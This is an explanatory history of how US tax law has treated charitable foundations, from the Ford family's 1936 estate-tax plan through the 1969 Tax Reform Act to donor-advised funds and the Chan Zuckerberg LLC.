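Selling leaves a founder with almost the same amount in both periods. Nearly all of the change comes from the lower income tax rate, which makes the deduction worth much less. Duquette confirmed to a sceptical reader in *Highlighting the (Elitist) History of the Charitable Contribution Income Tax Deduction* that donors can no longer come out ahead by giving. The 2025 law also stops donors from deducting each year's gifts up to 0.5% of their income. In an example from Journal of Accountancy's *How OBBBA alters charitable deduction strategies for 2025 and 2026*, a donor who earns $1 million and gives $100,000 saves $33,250 in tax in 2026, down from $37,000 in 2025.

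These figures apply only to gifts within the yearly limits, which depend on the type of gift and the recipient. The limits in the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025) continue in 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) notes that Congress made the 60% limit permanent.

| Gift | Limit if given to a public charity | Limit if given to a private foundation |
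|---|---|---|
| Cash | 60% of income | 30% of income |
| Appreciated stock | 30% of income | 20% of income |

Donors can carry any excess forward for five years, but this helps little when their wealth is far larger than their income. Suppose a founder with an income of $10 million a year gives a foundation $1 billion of stock in a listed company. He can deduct $2 million a year for six years, or $12 million, which saves him at most $4.2 million. If the company is not listed, his deduction is generally limited to what he paid for the shares (ThinkAdvisor, *What value of property contributed to charity can be taken into account*, 2024), so he saves almost nothing.

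Limits on deducting gifts were tighter in the mid-twentieth century. Donors could deduct gifts worth only up to 15% of their income until 1952, when Congress raised the limit to 20%, and they could not carry the excess forward until 1964. A founder could profit by giving a modest block of shares every year, but he could not deduct the full value of a whole company.

The tax price also assumes that the founder would otherwise have sold his shares. Many founders did not want to sell, and they owed no capital gains tax as long as they kept their shares. For an owner who wanted his family to keep the company, the estate tax was the greater threat, and Congress had set no limit on the estate tax deduction for charity.

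### The 1935 estate tax

The top estate tax rate was 45% in the early 1930s. The magazine Financial History (2017) reports that Congress raised it to 60% in 1934 through an amendment by Senator Robert La Follette Jr., whose father had campaigned against the trusts. The rate rose again in 1935, to 70% on estates of more than $50 million.

President Franklin Roosevelt had asked for higher taxes on great fortunes in his *Message to Congress on Tax Revision* (1935). He objected to the power that large inheritances carried as well as to the money, arguing that they perpetuated a "great and undesirable concentration of control" over other people's employment and welfare. The Senate Finance Committee reprinted that passage in its report on the bill. Roosevelt also quoted Carnegie, who had himself favoured heavy estate taxes and had written that "where wealth accrues honorably, the people are always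 silent partners".

Roosevelt was also under political pressure. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana was winning a large following with a plan to redistribute wealth. After the President's message was read, Long told the Senate, "I just want to say 'Amen.'" According to Time's *New Rabbit*, people in Washington spent the rest of the week arguing about Roosevelt's motives, and some critics thought he wanted to punish rich Republicans. Cutlip, a historian of public relations, cites Thomas Reeves's view that the New Deal was trying to outflank Long.

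Henry Ford believed the government had aimed the tax at the Ford Motor Company and wanted to force his family to sell, according to EBSCO's *Ford Foundation Is Established*. The Fords owned the whole company, so they had no outside shareholders to answer to, but almost all of their wealth was in it.

### How the Ford family kept the company

The Ford Foundation was established in January 1936, a few months after the new tax became law. Ford disliked the idea of a foundation. Abrahamson writes in *Control Stock* that Ford thought charity made people dependent and expected endowed foundations to be slow and to benefit insiders. But the prospect of losing the company bothered him more, and his lawyer showed him a way to keep it.

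The plan depended on two classes of stock. About 95% of the company's shares had no votes, and the remaining 5% had all of them. Henry Ford and his son Edsel wrote wills that left their non-voting shares to the foundation and their voting shares to the family. Since estates could deduct everything they left to charity, the heirs would owe tax only on the shares they inherited.

As a simplified example, suppose an owner dies with $100 million of stock, all taxable at 70%. If he leaves everything to his children, they owe $70 million and keep $30 million. Unless they have other money, they must sell most of the company to pay the tax. If he instead leaves $95 million of non-voting stock to a foundation, his children owe $3.5 million on the other $5 million, and they keep $1.5 million and every vote. The gift leaves them $28.5 million poorer and the Treasury $66.5 million poorer, so the public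 has in effect paid for 70% of the foundation's $95 million.

The heirs might have used the two classes of stock without a foundation, by selling non-voting shares to investors to pay the tax. But investors tend to pay less for shares in a family company if they cannot vote, as the foundation's own trustees concluded when they wanted to sell some of its stock in the 1950s. A foundation run by the family's friends would accept such shares much more readily, because it had no reason to object to the terms.

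Edsel Ford died first, in May 1943, aged 49. He owned 41.65% of the company. Time's *Death & Taxes* valued the whole company at $718 million and calculated that his estate might owe $225 million without a gift to charity. The company held about $231 million in cash and other liquid assets at the end of 1941, so the family could perhaps have paid the tax without selling shares, but only by leaving the business short of money. Edsel's non-voting shares went to the foundation.

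Henry Ford died in April 1947 and left another 55% of the company. Time's *No Model Change* reports that 1,804,140 non-voting shares went to the foundation and his 94,955 voting shares went to his four grandchildren and their mother, Edsel's widow. The family already held the rest of the voting stock, so it kept complete control. Time expected the estate tax to be no more than $66 million and thought the company had enough cash to cover it.

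The foundation ended up with 3,089,908 nonvoting shares, or 88% of the company. Abrahamson estimates that the heirs avoided $321 million in tax. Any such figure is uncertain because Ford shares had no market price, and guesses at the value of Henry's estate alone ran from $200 million to $700 million.

Tax is a much more convincing motive for Ford than for Rockefeller because the Fords set up their foundation just after a large tax increase and wrote their wills to fit it. The Ford Foundation says the full history is "much more nuanced and complex" and points out that Edsel chartered it with $25,000 and a broad public purpose. The family also had its own charities to support, including the Henry Ford Hospital. A wish to help them could explain a small family foundation, but not why the family gave away nearly nine-tenths of Ford Motor Company while keeping all the voting rights.

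The foundation gave away only about $1 million a year until Henry's death, when Time put its assets at more than $200 million. No law required it to give more, and a growing company had good reasons to reinvest its profits instead of paying dividends. The public had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in tax and had to wait for most of the charity. Grants rose sharply after 1950, and the foundation estimates that it has now given about $80 billion in today's money.

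Roosevelt wanted to stop families from passing on economic power. The Fords gave up most of the money but passed on all of the power, so in their case the tax produced a huge charity without achieving his stated purpose. The original arrangement ended less than ten years after Henry's death, when the trustees wanted to sell some of their shares to the public and the family agreed to let the buyers vote. According to Time's *The Ford Family Sells*, the heirs gained from the reorganisation and kept working control of the company. Founders of some AI companies also hold a larger share of the votes than of the wealth.

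### Other owners follow

Ford's plan was easy to copy. Over the next three decades, Abrahamson writes, businessmen created hundreds of foundations to avoid taxes and keep control of their companies. *Fortune* and *Dun's Review* recommended the method. In 1948 the *Virginia Law Review* published a guide for lawyers titled "The Use of Charitable Foundations for Avoidance of Taxes". It published a longer guide in 1949.

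Instead of creating non-voting stock, an owner could give his foundation ordinary shares and fill its board with relatives, who would vote the shares as a block. This protected the company from family quarrels as well as from taxes, because a cousin who needed money could not sell the foundation's shares. The foundation could also pay family members generous salaries to run it.

The evidence for these motives goes beyond a few famous cases. *Founders' Fortunes* cites a 1982 survey which found that half of the largest foundations created between 1940 and 1969 had begun with a gift of enough stock to control a company. The founders rated tax as an important reason. Few of those created before 1939 fitted this description. Some of the gifts were forty years old by then, so memories of motives may be unreliable, but the size of a founding gift is easier to check.

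The foundations' statements of purpose are weaker evidence. Abrahamson cites their standard legal language, which was broad enough to cover almost anything, as one reason to think most of these donors had few specific charitable aims. The Lilly Endowment, for example, was to support "religious, educational or charitable purposes". But the Rockefeller Foundation's purpose was just as broad, and its founder had spent years planning it.

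Senator Heyburn's 1910 warning was wrong about Standard Oil, but it described quite well what many owners were doing by the late 1940s. Those owners also gave a new grievance to Congress, which began tightening the rules in 1950.

### Inequality and the share of income given

*Inequality and philanthropy* (Duquette, 2018) found that between 1917 and 2012, high-income households gave away a smaller share of their income when inequality was higher. One might expect the reverse if rich people gave mainly to calm public anger about their wealth.

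He used federal tax data to follow the households with the highest incomes, including the top 0.1% and the top 0.01%. *Founders' Fortunes* reports that between 1945 and 1965, when inequality was low by historical standards, the top 0.1% roughly tripled the share of their income that they gave, and that they halved it between 1980 and 1990, as inequality rose.

Taxes could also explain the negative relationship between inequality and giving. High tax rates made giving cheap in the 1950s and may also have held inequality down, and the cuts of the 1980s reversed both effects. Duquette therefore controlled for other likely causes and still found the relationship. He also found it when he compared states, which is useful because changes in federal tax law affect every state at the same time.

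He is less sure why it happens. Kredell, in an article for the University of Southern California, reports two of his suggestions. People may give an amount that feels large to them but does not keep up with their fast-growing income, or they may become more distant from their neighbours as they grow richer and notice less of what others need. A later experiment that Duquette helped run gives the second idea some support. Ruble, also writing for the university, reports that people in a controlled setting were less likely to donate when differences in wealth were greater.

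The historical study has several limits as evidence about industrial fortunes. It starts in 1917, after Carnegie had paid for most of his libraries and Rockefeller had set up his foundation. Income tax returns do not include bequests, so the Fords' enormous ones are missing. The study also measures the share of income given, and a smaller share of a much larger income can still be more money. Most important, public anger tended to focus on a handful of famous men, and Rockefeller could have responded to it even if most of the thousands of rich households in the study did not.

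The study counts against the idea that a new concentration of wealth will automatically produce a matching rise in generosity. Duquette told Kredell that donors like Bill Gates and Warren Buffett "are not representative of the broader set of high-income people". Later, Duquette (2021) found in *The Evolving Distribution of Giving in the United States* that the largest donors' share of all household giving rose sharply between 1960 and 2012. Big gifts can therefore become more prominent even while high earners as a group give away a smaller share of their income.

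## Congressional investigations and the Tax Reform Act of 1969

In January 1950, President Harry Truman told Congress that business owners were misusing the tax exemption for charities. His Treasury Secretary, John Snyder, described foundations that served as "a cloak for controlling businesses". Congress had subsidised gifts to foundations since 1917 but required very little of the people who ran them. It did not impose strict rules until 1969, and for part of that time the loudest attacks on foundations came from the right.

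### The 1950 Revenue Act

The House of Representatives passed a severe bill that summer. It would have banned most financial dealings between a foundation and its donors, officers and trustees, or their relatives, and taxed any investment income that a foundation kept instead of spending on charity. Under its boldest measure, a family that controlled both a company and a foundation would get no income, gift or estate tax deduction for giving the company's stock to the foundation, because the House Ways and Means Committee thought "no completed gift" had taken place. The Ford family's plan had depended on the estate tax deduction.

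The Senate Finance Committee agreed that some donors were abusing foundations but found the House's remedies too harsh. According to Byrnes, the committee feared that a foundation could lose years of tax exemption over an honest mistake, such as paying a salary that an auditor later thought too high. The senators let donors go on doing business with their foundations at arm's length, on terms that strangers would accept. They deleted the rule on family companies because they expected charities to lose more in gifts than the Treasury would gain in tax.

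The final law mostly followed the Senate's version. A foundation could lose its tax exemption if it saved an "unreasonable" amount of income or gave an insider too good a deal. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore had to enforce vague standards with a penalty so drastic that the agency rarely imposed it.

Congress was firmer about charities that ran businesses. New York University's law school was receiving the profits of a macaroni company, and Representative Dingell warned that universities would eventually make all the noodles in the country. The 1950 Act taxed charities' profits from businesses unrelated to their charitable purposes. But family foundations usually held stock, and the new tax did not apply to their dividends.

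Tax advisers made good use of what the Senate had left open. Thomas Troyer, a tax lawyer who later worked at the Treasury, recalls in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000) that when he entered practice in 1958, the professional literature was recommending foundations, especially to clients with a large stake in a business. In May 1960 *Business Week* advised its readers to give a foundation company stock each year until their heirs could afford the estate tax on the rest. It said the "real motive behind most private foundations is keeping control of wealth". The magazine had not surveyed donors, but it was written for the kind of people who set up about 1,200 foundations a year in the 1950s.

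### Cox and Reece

In 1915 Frank Walsh accused the Rockefeller Foundation of helping capital against labour. By the early 1950s, conservatives in Congress were accusing the big foundations of using capitalists' money to support communism.

In April 1952 the House set up a Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations under Edward Cox of Georgia, who believed that foundations were funding "outright communists, fellow travelers, socialists, do-gooders". Some of his allies disliked the foundations' support for the United Nations. Others backed Senator Robert Taft for president and wanted to embarrass Dwight Eisenhower, whom several foundation directors supported. The committee sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations, reviewed 35,731 grants and found 63 questionable, or fewer than one in 500. Its report, which came out after Cox died, mainly recommended bigger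 tax incentives for giving and fuller public accounts.

Carroll Reece of Tennessee, who had attended one of the committee's eighteen sessions, persuaded the House to investigate again. His 1954 report complained that foundation staff were pushing universities towards left-wing social science. Two of the five members dissented, objecting that Reece had not let the foundations testify in their own defence.

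Reece's remedies resembled those that critics had proposed in the 1910s. He wanted foundations to close after ten to twenty-five years, spend their income within two or three years and accept a director representing the state government. Walsh's witnesses and Reece disagreed about whom the foundations served, but they all thought private boards had too much freedom.

Congress ignored Reece's plan. It raised the general limit on deductions to 20% of a donor's income while Cox was investigating, and in 1954 it allowed another 10% for gifts to churches, schools and hospitals. The limit for gifts to foundations stayed at 20%. Congress had begun to favour these other charities over foundations, but it justified this by the rising costs of colleges and hospitals, not by Reece's allegations.

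### Patman's campaign

Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, had spent decades attacking banks, monopolies and chain stores before he turned to foundations in 1961. He was more interested in their tax returns than their politics. He complained that great fortunes were escaping tax and leaving the burden to the "skim milk incomes of average, hard-working families". He once joked that every Rockefeller had his own foundation.

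In his first report, in 1962, Patman called for a halt to new foundations, a 25-year limit on how long a foundation could exist, and a ban on foundations owning more than 3% of any company. He borrowed his arguments for the time limit from Julius Rosenwald of Sears Roebuck, who had criticised perpetual endowments in the 1920s. In 1963 Patman reported that the IRS had failed to audit 433 of the 546 foundations he was studying, so nobody could be sure how common abuse was.

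Patman's evidence was uneven. Some of his figures were wrong, and he seldom showed whether a scandal was typical. He even blamed foundations for a stock market fall in 1962. Troyer writes that much of Congress detested him, and that a senior congressional aide warned Treasury officials that crediting him would ruin their proposals. The officials put their main acknowledgement of his work in one footnote in tiny type.

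Those proposals grew out of an argument over a different tax break. In 1964 Treasury officials asked the Senate Finance Committee to repeal the "Philadelphia nun" provision, which let a few very generous donors escape income tax. The senators were more interested in the foundations that received some of the gifts. To return the discussion to the year's main tax bill, the officials promised to study foundations and report early in 1965. Congress meanwhile extended the 30% limit to many more charities and let donors carry unused deductions forward for five years, but it excluded gifts to private foundations from both changes.

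### What the Treasury found

The Treasury Department (1965) surveyed about 1,300 foundations, including all those with at least $10 million. It concluded that most foundations behaved well, and praised their freedom to "experiment with new and untried ventures" and to dissent from prevailing attitudes. It found little support for Patman's claim that foundations were taking over the economy, and rejected a limit on how long foundations could exist. However, it found serious abuse among a minority.

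One donor borrowed from his foundation 29 times in five years. He repaid each loan before the foundation closed its annual accounts, so none appeared on the balance sheet, then borrowed some of the money again in the first days of the new year. At another foundation, the donor's children had an option to buy the stock he had donated for about $700,000. The foundation would have borne the loss if the stock had fallen. Six years later the stock was worth about $5.5 million, and the children bought it at the option price, which cost the foundation $4.8 million.

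The arm's-length standard did little to stop such deals. One foundation bought 20,000 shares from its donor at $20 each when they were trading at $18, paying $40,000 more than the market price. Four brokerage firms said the price was fair for so large a block, and the IRS could not prove otherwise. The rule against unreasonable saving was just as weak. A federal court let one foundation save its income for ten years so it could pay larger pensions later. About a quarter of all foundations spent less on charity in 1962 than they earned in interest, dividends and similar income.

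The officials also worried about foundations that controlled companies. Of the foundations they surveyed, 109 owned at least 20% of a company and 40 owned all of one. One foundation controlled 26 corporations, including a big-city newspaper, several banks and three large hotels.

Troyer, who helped to draft the study, published more of the survey data in 1966. The foundations had reported 213 holdings of 20% or more, about half of which paid nothing in the survey year. Among holdings of 50% or more, where the foundation could normally set the dividend itself, over 70% paid nothing.

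The survey gave no sign that these holdings were generally rising in value fast enough to make up for the lack of dividends, as they might have if the companies were reinvesting their profits. The data covered only one year, and Troyer admits that they were "hardly definitive". Still, a trustee who wanted income for charity would have had little reason to keep most of these stakes, which were obviously useful to a family that wanted to control a company.

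Patman and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee attacked the study as far too mild. Congress asked for written comments, received more than seventy, and passed no legislation on the subject for four years.

### The hearings of 1969

The tax system became a popular grievance in January 1969, when Treasury Secretary Joseph Barr testified about how easily rich people avoided tax. The Treasury disclosed that 21 people with incomes above $1 million had paid no income tax in 1967. The government was running deficits to pay for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and the Ways and Means Committee quickly scheduled hearings on tax reform, beginning with foundations.

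Patman opened by mocking a Mellon family foundation for spending untaxed money on the study of medieval tombstones in Bosnia. Fishman (2020), in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*, points out that the same foundation had published Carl Jung and Vladimir Nabokov, but the joke worked. The committee was more worried by Representative John Rooney's account of his primary race in Brooklyn against a rich opponent, Frederick Richmond. When Richmond visited a church or synagogue, he would announce a grant to it from his own foundation. Rooney had won, but he warned his colleagues that the same thing would probably happen in their districts.

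McGeorge Bundy testified on the third day. He had been national security adviser during the escalation in Vietnam and had run the Ford Foundation since 1966. Less than a week before the hearings began, the *New York Times* had reported that Ford had given $131,000 to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy, the senator assassinated in 1968, for up to a year of travel or study. Bundy called the grants educational, but the committee's senior Republican thought they looked more like severance pay. Ford had also paid for a voter registration drive in black neighbourhoods of Cleveland before Carl Stokes became the city's first black mayor. Bundy said the foundation had never considered how such a drive might affect an election, and few members believed him. One member who had arrived friendly to foundations said afterwards that they would "have to be brought down a peg".

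A few days later John D. Rockefeller 3rd, the oil magnate's grandson, told the committee that his gifts had entitled him to pay no income tax since 1961, but that he had voluntarily paid 5% to 10%. Senator Hollis had persuaded Congress in 1917 that such gifts were a good bargain for the public, but members of the committee now asked why a Rockefeller could choose which public purposes to pay for while everyone else had to pay tax.

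The foundations' witnesses mostly denied that the law needed changing and recommended better enforcement. That was a poor answer to a committee that had read the Treasury's examples, and Troyer remembers the members becoming angrier as witnesses repeated it. In May, while the committee was working on its bill, Justice Abe Fortas resigned from the Supreme Court after the press revealed that he had agreed to take $20,000 a year for life from the foundation of Louis Wolfson, a financier under criminal investigation.

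### What Congress changed

The House passed a bill in August, and President Richard Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on 30 December 1969. The final votes, 381 to 2 in the House and 71 to 6 in the Senate, are weak evidence of how members felt about foundations, because the Act covered the whole tax system.

#### Self-dealing

Congress banned almost all sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders, even on fair terms. Insiders include large donors, managers, their families and companies they control. A foundation may still pay an insider a reasonable salary for necessary work. The ban would have stopped the 29 loans and the children's purchase.

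A flat ban also blocks some deals that would help a charity, such as a donor's offer to sell it a building cheaply. Treasury officials had considered and rejected an exception for such bargains, partly because the IRS would have had to judge what each property was worth. Congress accepted the loss of these deals in return for a rule that was easier to enforce. Congress also replaced the threat of losing tax exemption with a series of rising penalty taxes, which the IRS could apply to small offences as well as large ones.

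#### Payout

A grant-making foundation now had to spend all its income each year, or 6% of its investment assets if that was more. The Treasury had suggested a minimum of 3% to 3.5%.

The rule put pressure on owners who used a foundation to store stock. Suppose a foundation's only asset was $100 million of shares in the donor's company, paying a 1% dividend. Before the rule, it had to give away at most its $1 million of income, and often less. Now it had to give away $6 million, so either the company had to pay six times the dividend or the foundation had to sell $5 million of shares every year. Some foundations could avoid this by using new gifts or income from other investments, which is one reason Treasury officials wanted a separate limit on foundations' ownership of companies.

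#### Excess business holdings

The 1969 Act generally limits a foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. If the founder's children own 15%, the foundation may own 5%, but if they own 25%, it may keep only 2%. A foundation that refuses to sell the excess eventually owes a tax of twice its value, so keeping the shares makes no financial sense.

The Amon G. Carter Foundation in Texas had its wealth in Carter Publications, which owned a newspaper and broadcasting stations in Fort Worth. According to Abrahamson, the foundation sold the media businesses for $115 million, in a deal that the press reported in January 1973 and that people at the time called the largest sale of communications properties ever. The foundation thereby gave up the power to decide who ran the city's newspaper. A foundation with $115 million in cash could invest it in many companies, and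 at the Act's original 6% rate it would have to give away at least $6.9 million a year.

Congress had allowed some older foundations up to 35 years to sell, but several large ones moved quickly. The Kresge Foundation offered the Ford Foundation 175,000 shares in the Kresge retail company in exchange for stock in Ford Motor, so that each foundation would depend less on its founder's business.

Lawyers still argue about whether this rule was necessary. Schmalbeck (2019) argues in *The Lesser Foundation Excise Taxes* that it does nothing useful, because the self-dealing ban already stops insiders from taking a foundation's money and the payout rule already makes the foundation spend. He adds that the rule discourages owners from giving away stock in a family business, and that Congress has repeatedly helped families keep such businesses when an owner dies. The Treasury had argued in 1965 that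 some favours are too subtle to police. For example, one foundation controlled a manufacturer with about 800 employees, and no auditor could check whether each had got the job through a connection with the donor. Schmalbeck is probably right that the other two rules prevent most of the financial loss to charity, but they do not stop a family from using tax-deductible gifts to keep control of a company. Whether that matters depends on whether one shares Roosevelt's objection to inherited economic power.

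#### The tax on investment income

The House wanted to tax foundations' investment income at 7.5%, and Congress settled on 4%. The Ways and Means Committee argued that everyone who could afford it should help pay for government, and that the tax was partly a fee for supervising foundations.

Neither argument holds up well. Rich universities could also afford such a tax but did not pay one. The revenue went into general spending, and within about eight years it was more than twice what the IRS needed to oversee all tax-exempt organisations. Troyer, who defends most of the Act, sees the tax as an expression of distrust. He says the same of another measure the Treasury had not proposed, a cut in the deduction for giving appreciated stock to most private foundations.

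#### Political spending

Congress had already barred charities from making lobbying a "substantial" part of their work, but a large foundation could do a good deal of lobbying without reaching that threshold. The 1969 Act penalised foundations for lobbying at all and for trying to influence particular elections. It also imposed several narrower limits, and Fishman and Troyer trace most of them to individual cases:

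| Case before the committee | New rule |
|---|---|
| Richmond's grants in Rooney's district | No spending to influence a specific election |
| Ford's grant in Cleveland | Voter drives only through nonpartisan groups active in at least five states, and not for a single election |
| Ford's grants to Kennedy's aides | Travel and study grants must meet set conditions, and the IRS must approve the selection process in advance |
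| Ford's grants to a disputed school experiment in Brooklyn | Foundations must account for how grantees other than public charities spend the money |

These rules made it harder for foundations to support civil rights work, which many Southern politicians already resented. Fishman writes that black Americans could see the restrictions as a racist backlash, and Whitney Young of the National Urban League described that feeling to the Senate. The clearest case is the voter registration rule, which still let foundations pay for national drives but not for a local campaign in a city where black voters might decide the next election.

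### The defeat of the forty-year limit

Senator Gore wanted to limit every foundation's existence to 25 years. The Senate Finance Committee agreed to a weaker version. After 40 years, a foundation would lose its tax exemption and its donors would lose their deductions, but it could continue operating as a taxpayer. Supporters feared that untaxed endowments would keep growing until they had too much influence over the economy and the government. The Treasury had investigated this in 1965 and found that foundations' wealth had grown no faster since 1950 than that of other large investors in stocks.

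Walter Mondale of Minnesota led the opposition on the Senate floor, and on 5 December the Senate rejected the limit by 69 votes to 15. This vote measures senators' opinion of foundations better than the final vote on the Act, because it concerned only foundations and came after a year of hearing the worst about them. Rockefeller's own advisers had offered Congress a time limit in 1911. By 1969 senators had a record of foundation work to judge, and the bill dealt with specific abuses, so a senator could vote against Gore without seeming to excuse the 29 loans.

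### Bundy's testimony or two decades of abuse?

One popular account blames the Act on the Ford Foundation. Kai Bird, in a biography of Bundy and his brother, writes that Congress "proceeded to punish Bundy" for his political grants and unapologetic manner. Bundy later admitted that he had testified badly and said this was partly because he was tired.

Troyer answers that Congress had known about the central abuses since 1950. Most of the Act can be checked against the earlier proposals.

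| Subject | House bill, 1950 | Treasury study, 1965 | Final Act, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with insiders | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Unspent money | Tax on unspent income | Spend all income, or 3–3.5% of assets if higher | Spend all income, or 6% of assets if higher |
| Control of companies | No deduction for stock in a family-controlled company | 20% limit and a delayed deduction | 20% limit, counting insiders' shares |
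| Tax on all investment income | None | None | 4% |
| Political spending | No new limits | No new limits | New limits |

Bundy cannot have caused the rules on self-dealing, payout and company ownership, because versions of all three existed before he left the Johnson administration. Troyer acknowledges that he worked on the Treasury study, which gives him an interest in this conclusion. But the House bill of 1950 predates his involvement, and Fishman also traces most of the significant changes to the Treasury study or to concerns from the 1940s.

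The record of abuse explains the timing less well. Troyer writes that foundations' behaviour hardly changed between 1965 and 1969, yet Congress did nothing with the Treasury's study for four years and then acted within twelve months. The difference was public anger about tax avoidance, which led to a large tax bill to which Congress could attach the Treasury's proposals. Bundy's testimony probably made the Act harsher, but the committee had put foundations at the top of its list before he testified. The Ford grants led to most of the limits on political spending.

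The two complaints were also largely about different foundations. The donors who borrowed from their own charities usually ran small, little-known family foundations. Ford, by contrast, had professional staff, and its public programme angered Congress. Treasury officials could not find a workable way to separate well-run foundations from badly run ones, so Congress applied the same rules to both.

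### How long the old terms lasted

Congress granted the charitable deduction in 1917 and did not seriously restrict foundations until 1969, so donors enjoyed very favourable terms for about fifty years. Congress tightened the rules in stages, requiring foundations to file financial returns in 1943, setting weak limits on self-dealing in 1950 and, from 1954, allowing smaller deductions for gifts to foundations than for gifts to other charities.

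The accusations of communism had produced almost nothing by comparison. Cox and Reece had the attention of the press and a frightened public, but they could not show that many grants were subversive, and Congress made giving more attractive during their investigations. Patman and the Treasury could point to particular loans, share sales and unpaid dividends. They could also say that ordinary taxpayers were making up the lost revenue, a stronger complaint than any about professors' politics.

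In 1969 donors lost much of the control they had been able to keep after a gift. They could no longer trade with their foundations, leave the money idle or use a foundation to hold a majority of the family company. They kept the tax exemption, a deduction, and the rights to choose the trustees and to create a foundation that would last forever. Congress did not enact the Treasury's proposal to limit the donor's family to a quarter of the board after 25 years.

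Even the loss of control was slow. An owner who copied the Ford plan in 1936, when it was new, had 33 years before Congress acted. If his foundation then qualified for the longest transition period, it could have kept its controlling stake until about 2004.

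## Loosened rules, new legal forms and the Microsoft fortune, 1970–2025

Congress began to relax the 1969 rules within seven years. It kept the ban on self-dealing but reduced the amount foundations had to spend and cut the tax on their investment income. Donors also began using two other ways to hold money for good causes, the donor-advised fund and the limited liability company, which are not subject to many of the 1969 rules.

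### Easier terms for foundations

The 1969 Act alarmed donors into organising. According to Hall, John D. Rockefeller 3rd and John Gardner, a former cabinet secretary, helped create the Filer Commission, a private body that sponsored research on charities. Its members later founded a national trade association, Independent Sector. Conservatives were building their own foundations and think tanks in the same years, so foundations gained defenders in both parties.

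Congress fixed foundations' minimum payout at 5% of assets in 1976, down from the original 6%, and in 1981 it dropped the rule that they pay out all their income if it exceeded that minimum. The second change mattered a lot when interest rates were high. Under the old rule, a foundation with $100 million in bonds paying 12% had to give away $12 million a year, and its endowment lost roughly a tenth of its buying power to inflation each year. After 1981 it could give away $5 million and reinvest $7 million, which offset most of that loss. Charities received less at first, but the foundation could keep giving for longer.

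Congress also halved the 4% tax on investment income in 1978. Schmalbeck thinks it did so mainly because the tax had raised surprisingly large sums. In 1984 Congress offered a rate of 1% to foundations that increased their payout. According to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income of private foundations*, the test compared each year's spending with the foundation's own recent average. A foundation that doubled its grants after a disaster raised its average, which made the lower rate harder to get in later years. In December 2019 Congress replaced both rates with a flat 1.39%, close to the average of 1.36% foundations had paid in 2015, when the tax brought in $665 million.

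Two other changes helped owners of companies. In 1984 Congress temporarily restored the full deduction for giving listed stock to a foundation, and in 1998 it made the deduction permanent. In 2018 Congress let a foundation own all of a company if the profits go to charity and the donor's family does not run the business. This helped Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation, but it would not have helped the Fords, because they ran their family's company.

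Many large foundations now spend little more than the legal minimum. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) found a median payout of 5.1% in 2024 among the 144 private foundations with more than $1 billion. Foundations earned an average of 7.2% a year on their investments over the five years to 2025, so a typical one could meet the rule and still grow. The Lilly Endowment, now the largest, paid out 3% in 2024 because its shares in the drug company Eli Lilly had soared. Collins and colleagues, who work for a progressive think tank that wants stricter rules, blame weak enforcement and clever accounting for low payouts. But the law lets foundations spend a year's required amount during the following year, so a low payout in one year can be legal.

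### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, known as the sponsor. The donor gives money or shares to the sponsor and takes the tax deduction at once. The sponsor legally owns the gift and invests it. The donor later recommends grants, which the sponsor nearly always approves. Community foundations have offered such accounts since the 1930s, but the accounts became a mass product only after 1991, when the investment company Fidelity set up a charity to sponsor them.

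Since the sponsor is a public charity, the donor gets the more generous deduction limits. The difference is greatest for the founder of an unlisted company, who can deduct almost nothing if he gives his shares to a private foundation. If he gives $10 million of shares to a donor-advised fund instead, he can deduct the full amount, provided his income is high enough, and save up to $3.5 million in income tax at 2026 rates. Mark Zuckerberg gave listed Facebook shares this way, contributing about $500 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2012 and nearly $1 billion in 2013.

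No law requires a donor-advised fund to pay out anything. Collins and colleagues report that sponsors of these funds make up 11 of the 20 American charities that receive the most in contributions. Four of the largest sponsors held an average of $6.84 for every dollar they granted in 2025. That is a payout of about 15% a year, nearly three times the median for the biggest foundations, although Collins and colleagues present it as hoarding. Some accounts may still have made no grants for years, which the average would not show, and sponsors do not have to publish figures for each account. A private foundation can also count a grant to a donor-advised fund towards its own 5% payout requirement, even if no working charity receives the money that year.

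In 2006, Congress extended the 20% limit on company ownership to these funds but did not add a payout rule.

### The philanthropic LLC

In December 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, announced that during their lives they would give 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, to advance human potential and equality. The shares would go to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is an ordinary business form, and a couple who own one are taxed much as if they held its assets themselves.

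Critics called the plan a tax dodge. Zuckerberg replied that moving shares into the LLC brought no deduction, whereas giving them to a foundation would have brought one immediately. He said he had chosen an LLC because it could make grants, invest in businesses and take part in policy debates. He was right about the transfer, but when the LLC gives shares to a charity, the couple can deduct the gift and avoid capital gains tax on the shares, so an LLC mostly delays the tax benefit.

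The bigger difference is control. Facebook told investors that Zuckerberg would decide how to vote the LLC's shares and that he meant to keep a majority of the votes for the foreseeable future. Unlike the Fords, he did not need a friendly foundation to keep control. He already had shares with extra votes and could transfer them to the LLC without risking his control.

| | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund | Philanthropic LLC |
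|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | When the money goes in, under the tighter limits | When the money goes in, under the looser limits | Only when the LLC gives to a charity |
| Tax on investment income | 1.39% | None | Ordinary taxes, paid by the owners |
| Yearly payout | About 5% | None | None |
| Disclosure | Public return naming grants and large donors | Sponsor lists grants but need not link them to donors | None required |
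| Control of shares | Up to 20% of a company, counting insiders' shares | Sponsor owns them, and the 20% limit applies | Owners vote them, with no limit |
| Political spending | No lobbying or campaigning | No campaigning; sponsor may lobby a little | Anything election law allows |

Zuckerberg and Chan's promise is also weaker than a gift to a foundation. A donor cannot take back money given to a foundation, but the owners of an LLC can still decide to keep theirs. If they die with the shares still in the company, the estate tax applies unless they leave the shares to charity. The state gives an LLC less help than a foundation and so has less reason to regulate it, but the public has only the owners' word that the money will reach a charity.

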